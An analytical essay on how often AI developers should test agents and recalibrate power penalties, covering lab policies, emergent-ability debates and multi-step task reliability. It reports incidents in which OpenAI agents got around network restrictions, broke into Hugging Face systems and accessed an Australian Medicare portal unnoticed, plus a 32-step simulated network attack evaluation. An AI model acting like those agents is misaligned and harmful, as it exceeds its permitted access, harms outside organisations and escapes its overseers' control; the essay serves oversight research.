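Anthropic used to schedule its tests by both computing power and time. Its first policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but relaxed the three-month one to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

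An advantage of a compute trigger is that tests become more frequent when training speeds up. If an agent's power doubled with every fourfold increase in compute, testing at each increase would keep the ratio to about two, plus any growth during the correction, whether the increase took a month or a year. But the trigger fails when power grows for other reasons. Bengio and his co-authors note that the large gains in AI reasoning during 2025 came mostly without larger training runs. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI had given much the same reason for testing more frequently.

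Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, relies mainly on scheduled reports. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they were no more than 30 days before publication. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 rewrite that introduced these reports, explains that they assess the overall level of risk as well as listing test results. In the worst case, the latest report would describe models as they were seven months earlier. If power doubled every six months, it would by then be about 2.2 times the reported level.

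Two further commitments shorten this in the cases that matter most. Anthropic will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Those 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, and the model may already have had the relevant ability for some time. But these deadlines apply to publishing, and the company can test its models more often than it reports on them.

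According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its models must pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. This makes sense if power depends on access as well as skill. A model that gains access to the internet and a company's files becomes much more powerful without having learned anything. Developers decide when to grant that access, so they can schedule a test just before it.

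Stage reviews are less useful against skills that a model picks up between reviews, since research within a stage may go on for months. OpenAI's plans partly address this. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time). The company called its guidelines initial and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

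In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), treats evaluation as part of a model's whole lifecycle and recognises the importance of continuously assessing whether safeguards work. Gilbert + Tobin describe lighter tests at set trigger points during development, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards.

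A full assessment before sale comes late if the developer is already using the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they start training a frontier model or use it internally, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* on December 1, 2026. Under the proposal, regulators could block either step.

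A yearly interval has already proved too long elsewhere. Bengio and his colleagues first published the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence for governments, in January 2025 and planned to update it annually. By October they had concluded that the field was moving far too fast for one report a year, and they began issuing updates in between.

### How long a correction takes

Measuring a model's capabilities can take only a few days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the higher of two danger levels in its framework. It had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached that conclusion the night before.

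Putting new protections in place took longer. After reaching that conclusion, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. But eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because they hadn't yet moved to more secure systems. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

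Pauses like these could make a slow correction less dangerous, but only if developers suspect the jump. An agent that isn't running can't use the power that its penalty fails to cover, so developers who stop it as soon as they suspect a jump can take weeks to correct the penalty without adding to the risk.

Slowing development helps in a different way, by lengthening D. Anthropic has delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. If power doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks. A six-week delay would therefore be useful against steady growth, but its effect would be small compared with a fivefold jump.

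### How late developers learned of two incidents in 2026

In two cases in 2026, OpenAI found out what its agents had done well after the event. Neither case involved a power penalty, but both are evidence of how long an AI developer can take to notice that an agent has gone beyond its limits.

In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion to July 11–13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it connected the intrusion with its agents and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly on July 21.

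In the second case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The access took place early on June 19 Australian time (June 18 UTC). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10.

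| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised access | July 11 | June 19 |
| OpenAI learns of its agents' role | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Delay before OpenAI knew | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells the organisation affected | July 20 | September 10 |
| Total delay | 9 days | 83 days |

Neither discovery came from a scheduled check. In the Hugging Face case, part of the evidence was that both companies had found the same stolen credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Medicare access only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review earlier activity. Without that incident, the Medicare access might have gone unnoticed for longer.

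The Australian government was slow as well. OpenAI's email went to an address for tips from the public, where Services Australia's staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also said an investigation would look into why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

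These delays are long enough for a sudden jump in power, though steady growth would add relatively little during them. An agent whose power doubles every six months gains about 3 or 4% in nine days and 23% in 54. In the Hugging Face case, Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents gained administrator control of several systems in under 13 hours. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it had ended.

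The damage was limited in both cases, and OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. This was well before the developer knew about the attack. That somewhat eases the concern about irreversibility, though developers can hardly count on their agents' targets to stop them.

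More alerts might not have been enough, since OpenAI's staff already had several earlier signs of trouble. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet when it wasn't allowed to. On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, an alert led responders to the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. After another alert on July 5, responders took the affected service offline the same day and added new restrictions. The tests resumed two days later, on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet.

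The Hugging Face intrusion also complicates the case for testing more often, because it happened during a test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. To measure an agent's real power, an evaluator has to let the agent use it, at least within a test environment, so every extra test carries some risk.

Two incidents at one company can't establish a typical delay. Agents that developers catch within minutes rarely make the news, so reported cases make typical delays look longer than they are. But the reports also omit an unknown number of cases that developers still haven't found, and those have the longest delays.

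OpenAI has since set much faster targets. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that a new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also describes another incident, on September 20, when a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

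## Why steady improvement can look like a jump

Engineers have months to correct a power penalty if their agent's power grows steadily, but no time if it jumps. Much of the evidence for jumps comes from tests of language models, where scores on some tasks stay near zero across many model sizes and then shoot up. Many of these jumps may be *metric artifacts*, meaning that the scoring rule makes a steady improvement look sudden. But an agent's power can depend on its skills in the same way as those scores do, and in that case its power really does jump, even though its skills improve steadily.

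### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that extending the trend from smaller models would not predict such an ability. They measured size mainly by the computing power used in training, which mostly rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

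Arithmetic was one of the main examples of a sudden jump. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. Scores then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), quotes figures for three-digit addition alone: 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

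A test called Word in Context shows why this worried people. It measures how well a model understands word meanings. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance. So a model family's failure at every size so far was poor evidence that the next size would fail too. Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way.

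### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words or digits. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and the correct answer is L tokens long. If the model's errors are independent of each other, the chance that the whole answer is right is

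exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

A researcher could instead count how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This is the token edit distance, and its expected value is roughly

expected token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Here are both scores for a five-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
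| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The chance per token rises by 0.2 from each row to the next. The expected number of errors falls by one each time, but accuracy rises by 0.14 and then by 0.42. Someone who looked only at accuracy might think the model had suddenly learned to add.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right token. Researchers have often found that loss falls smoothly as models grow. If it follows a power law in the number of parameters N, then

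p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Suppose the loss starts at 1.2 and every tenfold increase in size cuts it to a third. Over four sizes of model, p goes from 0.30 to 0.67, 0.88 and 0.96. Accuracy on five-token answers goes from 0.2% to 14%, 51% and 80%. The same smooth law holds throughout, but the smallest model seems unable to do the task at all.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. With two options, a rise in the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score for a two-option question is the squared difference between 1 and the right option's probability, so the same rise lowers it only from 0.26 to 0.24.

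This explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. If a hundred questions cross the halfway mark at very different model sizes, the average score rises gradually. The average jumps only if many questions cross at about the same size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the general case as a continuous score with a pass mark, and shows that the pass rate can rise sharply while the underlying score improves smoothly.

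Small tests make steady improvement look even more like a jump. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.3, it gets about 0.24% of five-token answers right. On a test with 100 questions, it would score zero 78% of the time. On a test with 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right, and researchers would see that it had some ability.

A smooth curve can also look like a step when it is drawn from only a few models with large gaps in size between them. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Similarly, three weeks of fast growth looks like a jump to engineers who test every quarter.

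### The tests on GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they counted only fully correct answers, the models seemed to acquire the ability abruptly on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, improvement was smooth, so the difference must come from the scoring.

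They then wrote more test questions. The larger tests showed that even the smallest models were better than chance at both tasks. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the p^L formula predicts.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published results. They looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks that was the source of many claimed emergent abilities. Using labels that Wei had assigned by hand, they found jumps under only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Two of those, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases.

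BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the jumps rarely showed up under scores other than those two. The 92% figure would mean less if nearly all the tasks used only those two. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that there were many chances to find a jump. At least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about ten model families give close to 90,000 combinations, and a few of them would probably look abrupt by luck.

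LaMDA's outputs were public, so researchers could rescore them. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-3 tests. Berti and colleagues note that it covers only three tasks, and that LaMDA's scores on one of them hadn't jumped under the original grading either.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result by crediting a network only when it classified several handwritten characters in a row correctly. As far as they knew, no one had reported emergent abilities in vision models before.

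### Whether partial credit measures the skill

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument in their 2022 paper, where they wrote that exact-match scoring can disguise small improvements that compound. They also checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss improved even among small models whose test scores hadn't moved.

But they didn't think scoring explained everything. On three tasks where a model has to write out an answer, the jump remained even with scores that give partial credit. Many classification tasks also showed jumps, although they don't require long answers that must be entirely correct. Schaeffer and colleagues' point about multiple choice partly answers the second objection.

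On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together among smaller models and separated only at a certain size, where performance rose. The pass-mark explanation doesn't fully account for this. A smooth loss curve can hide such a change, as it did here, because loss tracks only the right answer, whereas a model's choice depends on how the options compare.

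Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about token edit distance, which measures how similar two strings of digits look. A model could improve on this measure without getting much better at addition. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The score can also be too harsh. A model that answers 10000 when the correct sum is 9999 is off by one but has every digit wrong.

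This objection is stronger against edit distance as a measure of arithmetic than against Schaeffer and colleagues' main result. A model that usually gets four digits out of five right is not four-fifths of the way to being a useful calculator, because nobody could rely on its sums. But it has learned something, and if its accuracy per digit keeps improving at the same pace, researchers can work out roughly when it will start getting whole answers right.

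Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic vertical axis that Schaeffer and colleagues used to plot the results of their larger tests. Every tenfold increase takes up the same height on this axis, so a rise from 10% to 100% looks no steeper than one from 0.1% to 1%. Berti and colleagues ask whether going from 10% to 100% isn't a significant jump. It is significant for anyone affected by the results, but the logarithmic chart shows whether someone could have predicted the rise from the smaller models.

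Averages can also mislead. Zhao gives the example of a test that mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, and three increasingly large models score 80%, 70% and 70% on them. On the hard half, they score 10%, 20% and 50%. The overall scores are 45%, 45% and 60%, which looks like a plateau followed by a jump, even though scores on the hard questions rose each time.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Some jumps remain even under continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models can't have emergent abilities.

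### When power depends on finishing

A power penalty needs a score that tracks attainable utility, and sometimes that score gives partial credit. If a warehouse robot has to move 32 crates, earns 1/32 for each one it moves, and succeeds with probability p each time, its attainable utility is p. Its power to move crates therefore grows at the same pace as its reliability.

Other goals give no reward until the agent has finished. Suppose the robot must complete 32 steps in a row to reach the server room, it succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. If we ignore discounting, its attainable utility for being in the server room is p^32. This is the same as the exact-match formula, but here it describes what the robot can do, so changing the scoring rule would not make its power rise gradually.

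In the table below, the robot's reliability rises by one percentage point a month, and the engineers test it every three months. The numbers are made up.

| Month | Reliability per step | Expected reward for moving 32 crates | Chance of reaching the server room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3% |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 27% |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 72% |

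The robot's chance of reaching the server room nearly triples between quarterly tests. If the designers can tolerate real power of up to twice measured power, their recalibration window is about two months, so quarterly tests are too infrequent. They could wait the whole year for the crate goal, because a success rate of 0.87 can't double. So a penalty that used only goals like moving crates would look up to date while the robot's chance of reaching the server room rose from 1% to 72%.

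The penalty depends on the difference an action makes. Suppose a key card lets the robot skip 16 of the 32 steps. Taking the card raises the robot's chance of reaching the server room by 10 percentage points at a reliability of 0.87, and by 25 points at 0.96. If the scale term comes mostly from other goals and stays about the same, a penalty based on the older estimate of 0.87 would be about 40% of what it should be at 0.96. At 0.99 the card adds only 13 points, because by then the robot can usually get in without it.

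An agent that can retry unnoticed doesn't have to be reliable. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63%. The dangerous rise in such an agent's power therefore comes much earlier than the table suggests, at a skill level where a short test would probably show no successes.

Reinforcement learning also has a counterpart to the multiple-choice grade. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value can change its behaviour completely when two nearly equal values swap order. If the robot values taking the card at 0.49 and leaving it at 0.50, it leaves the card every time. If the value of taking it rises by 0.02, the robot takes it every time.

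Few real goals are purely all-or-nothing, though. A robot that gets only halfway to the server room may find something else useful on the way. The random auxiliary rewards in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds covered the whole board, so partial progress usually earned some reward. Goals that reward partial progress reveal growing skill earlier, but they can understate how much the agent gains once it can complete the whole chain of steps.

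### How well the multiplication holds

Long tasks turn small gains in reliability into large gains in what an agent can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the length of task that a model can complete with probability s, if it gets each step right with a constant probability p and can't correct its mistakes:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99%, the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9%, 693. When the error rate is low, halving it roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete with the same chance of success. On a short test, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% might look like the end of progress, although the model can now complete tasks ten times as long.

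Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

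The chance of getting each step right fell as the task went on, partly because the conversation was getting longer and partly because models made more mistakes when the history contained their earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues showed this second effect by planting errors in the history. Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem.

Such reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one go. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while R1, the version that reasons, managed over 100. Under the formula, a 25-fold increase in length requires cutting the error rate per step by a factor of more than twenty. This was therefore a large improvement in the underlying skill rather than a small one magnified by compounding.

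Results from other work on agents also depart from the formula. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) starts with a simple case of four software repairs. An agent that succeeds at each one 80% of the time completes all four only about 41% of the time, so a low success rate on a long job doesn't by itself show a special weakness with long jobs. But the paper also cites a test called ChainSWE, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from correct code and only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

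In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the Qwen3 30B model completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula predicts 33%. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist in their errors. This can't lower the chance of a flawless run, but it can make agents less likely to notice a mistake and recover. On average, the ten models in the study did better than the formula predicts, completing 76.3% of short tasks and 50.5% of long ones, compared with a prediction of about 34%.

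An evaluator who estimates an agent's success on a long task by multiplying its success rates on single steps will get too high an estimate if the agent's mistakes make later steps harder, and too low an estimate if the agent can recover from them. Underestimating is the dangerous error for a power penalty, and tests that each cover only one step can easily miss an agent's ability to recover from mistakes.

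### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published both kinds of score for the same task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the task, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours.

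Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three runs out of ten. No earlier model had finished any, so Mythos Preview gained a new ability if we count completed attacks, but improved by only about a third if we count average steps.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) concludes that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. A developer that recalibrated a power penalty only when releasing a new model would miss a change like this.

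Ten runs is a small number, however. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least as large as three runs against six would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Opus's score of zero is uncertain too, since a model that finishes 5% of its runs would fail all ten about 60% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues' warning about small tests applies here as well as to arithmetic.

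If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, we could calculate the reliability per step from the completion rate. The table shows the results for completion rates of 30% and 60%, and for 1% as a stand-in for a model that almost never finishes. It also shows how many steps such a model would complete on average if each run ended at the first step it couldn't get past.

| Completion rate | Reliability needed per step | Average steps completed |
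|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.96 | 18 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 25 |

On these assumptions, an increase in reliability from 0.87 to 0.96 takes a model from almost never finishing to finishing nearly a third of the time. But the averages don't fit the assumptions, because a model with a 1% completion rate should average about 6 steps, and Opus averaged 16. To average 16, it would need a reliability of about 0.953. It would then finish around 22% of its runs, and the chance of it finishing none out of ten would be about 9%. Mythos Preview also averaged more steps than its completion rate implies, 22 instead of 18.

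The most likely explanation is that the steps aren't equally hard and that some of the hardest come late. In an extreme version, step 17 is the only one a model can fail. A model that always fails it averages 16 steps and never finishes. A model that completes it 30% of the time averages about 21 steps and finishes three runs in ten. This matches the results for Opus and Mythos Preview better than assuming all steps are equally hard does, although choosing step 17 as the hard one guarantees the match with Opus.

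The two explanations have different consequences for measuring power. If all the steps are equally hard, evaluators can track reliability on ordinary steps and calculate when a model will start to finish. If one hard step holds the model back, evaluators learn almost nothing about when it will finish from its reliability on the other 31, and the completion rate is its reliability on the hard one. The average number of steps completed stays at 16 until the model makes progress on that step. AISI's averages and completion rates don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

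Partial-credit scores reveal steady improvement only if they are fine enough. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators can group the 32 steps into nine milestones and score a model by how many it reaches. A model that gets better at a difficult step within a milestone gains no credit until it completes every step in that milestone.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and models lost nothing by setting off alarms. In a well-defended network, one mistake might end the attack, so success would depend even more on getting every step right. However, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a model with a higher limit might finish more often.

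### Why a predictable jump can still be dangerous

Schaeffer and colleagues' result is good news for forecasting. If a task's completion rate jumps because steady improvements in its many steps multiply, evaluators who measure those steps can predict the jump, even while the completion rate is still zero. A record of sudden jumps in test scores is therefore weak evidence that dangerous abilities will arrive without warning.

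But the forecast has to be precise. In a chain of 32 equal steps, a reliability of 0.95 per step gives a 19% chance of finishing, and 0.97 gives 38%. An evaluator who estimated the reliability at 0.96, plus or minus 0.01, couldn't tell which of these the agent had. Someone would also have to make the forecast and put it into the penalty. A penalty that uses only the agent's past record of completed tasks would still change too late.

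The result is much less reassuring about how fast power can grow. A fall in edit distance from 1.5 tokens to 0.5 is steady, but an agent that needs a password to open a door must get the whole password right, and its success rate can rise abruptly. Both measures are correct, since edit distance describes the agent's skill and the success rate describes what it can do with that skill.

Smooth measures of skill also leave out the number of steps a task takes. Suppose the warehouse robot gets each step right 87% of the time and needs 32 steps to reach the server room, which gives it about a 1% chance of getting there. Then it discovers that a key card opens a side door, which shortens the route to 8 steps. Its chance immediately rises to 33%, although it is no better at any single step.

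## Abrupt learning that remains under continuous measures

Some jumps remain even when researchers replace a pass-or-fail score with a continuous measure, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover these jumps, because under it, the continuous measure should rise smoothly. They are also harder to plan for than jumps produced by many small improvements multiplying, since engineers may have no steadily rising score to extrapolate from.

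### Three axes on which a jump can occur

A jump can occur between models of different sizes, between two points in one model's training, or between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The seed is the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Each kind of jump would make the warehouse engineers' power estimate wrong in a different way.

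| Axis | What happens in the warehouse | How the estimate goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | The engineers give the robot a larger network | They keep the estimate they made for the old one |
| Time within a run | The robot learns in February what key cards do | They don't test it again until March |
| Random seed | The engineers retrain the same network from scratch | They assume the new copy is only as able as the first |

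A graph of test scores against model size usually shows only one trained model at each size, so a jump in scores could come from the larger size or from a lucky random seed, and the two are easy to confuse.

### A threshold in training loss

Model size may be the wrong thing to plot, since a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead plotted scores against pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting its training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on about 3 trillion tokens each and tested them on twelve tasks throughout training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

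Scores improved from the start on eight of the tasks. On the other four, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU (an English exam), C-Eval (a Chinese exam), and a set of maths word problems in each language.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures, and the threshold remained. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score did improve before that, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers, so this need not be the hidden steady progress that Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question, and puts 70% on one option at random and 10% on each of the others. Its Brier score, the sum of the squared errors over all four options, averages 1.02, where lower is better. If it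 learns to put 25% on every option, it scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

A threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. With the amount of training text fixed, loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears only when the loss is below η, a model needs at least this many parameters:

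N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With made-up values of 1.7 for L∞, 0.3 for α and 1 billion for N₀, a loss threshold of 2.2 corresponds to about 10 billion parameters. Models with 1 billion and 5 billion parameters would have losses of 2.7 and 2.3, and both would score at chance. A 20-billion-parameter model would have a loss of 2.1 and do better than chance.

This kind of threshold is less serious for a power penalty than a sudden jump would be, because scores climbed gradually once the loss had passed 2.2. Engineers who tested the model regularly would see its scores start to rise and could update the penalty as usual. But, as with the Word in Context test, they could not predict the rise from the flat part of the curve.

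A loss of 2.2 can't serve as a general warning threshold either. Loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so developers can't directly compare values from different training sets. Du and colleagues also didn't apply continuous measures to the maths problems, and they caution that larger models won't necessarily have further thresholds.

### Two groups of outcomes from the same training

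Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied the effect of luck by training hundreds of small models at each size on two tasks, changing only the random seed. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out the sequence from one to the other. In the addition task, it adds long numbers and writes the answer backwards, with extra markers to help it keep track of the digits.

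The researchers trained 250 models per size for counting and 200 for addition, using sequences of up to 30 numbers and sums of up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on sequences of 60 numbers and sums of 40 digits, to see whether the models had learned a rule that worked at longer lengths.

At many sizes, the addition models split into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. As size increased, the share of models scoring above 20% rose fairly gradually, and so did the average score of those models. But the most common score jumped at a certain size. If 45% of runs succeed at one size and 55% at the next, the most common result changes from failure to success, even though the success rate rose by only 10 percentage points.

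This explains why graphs with one model per size can show very different trends. On the counting task, the models trained with seed 93 improved in a sudden leap as size increased, while those trained with seed 205 improved almost in a straight line. Seed 93 itself doesn't cause the leap, because the same seed gives unrelated starting weights at different sizes. Each model is a separate draw, and a leap appears when one comes from the failing group and the next size up comes from the successful group.

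In one case, the odds themselves changed abruptly. None of the smallest addition models succeeded, but a clear group of successes appeared as soon as the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Attention heads are the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to draw on. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs still failed at that size, so a developer who trained one model per size would probably conclude that the ability needs a much larger model than it does.

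To check whether the two groups were an artifact of the metric, the researchers took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged these losses over the test. This measure changes only slightly when the model's probabilities change slightly, so a pass/fail threshold can't be causing the split. The addition models still formed two groups. The counting models split less cleanly because the failing ones were more spread out.

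### The same pattern in a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate runs. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, with random ones, then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the half-billion-parameter version.

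When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all scored around 25% or better. Size had a similar effect, since the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached this level with the 10% mixture.

The split at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave a p-value below 0.001. Loss also revealed separate groups among the weakest models that accuracy had hidden, which is the opposite of what a metric artifact would produce. The models' training losses, by contrast, formed a single smooth peak, so training loss would be a poor guide to which group a model belonged to.

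These results concern a narrower skill than answering MMLU's exam questions correctly. Guessing scores 25% on a four-option exam, so the two groups differ in whether a model answers in the required format, and many models in the better group know few of the answers. The experiment also shows how a partly erased model relearns a skill, which may differ from how a new model learns it.

Learning the format might also explain part of Du and colleagues' threshold, but it can't explain all of it. Scores on another multiple-choice test with similar prompts, on reading comprehension, improved from the start. Their maths problems had no options to choose from.

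Format can still greatly affect power. A robot that knows the layout of a whole building but can't send a valid command to a door has no power to open it. When it learns the command, everything it knew about the building becomes useful at once.

An experiment on English grammar shows how an ordinary test could miss the difference between two such models. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, and all the training questions fitted both rules. Both rules turn "The guard can run" into "Can the guard run?", but only moving the main auxiliary produces proper English from "The guard who can't swim does run".

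With one training mixture, most of the six-layer models scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two rules, while some scored 0%. Models following either rule scored about 100% on sentences like those in training. Similarly, engineers who test the warehouse robot only on the door it trained with can't tell whether it has learned that this card opens this door or that cards open doors in general. They would measure the same power in either case, even if they tested more often.

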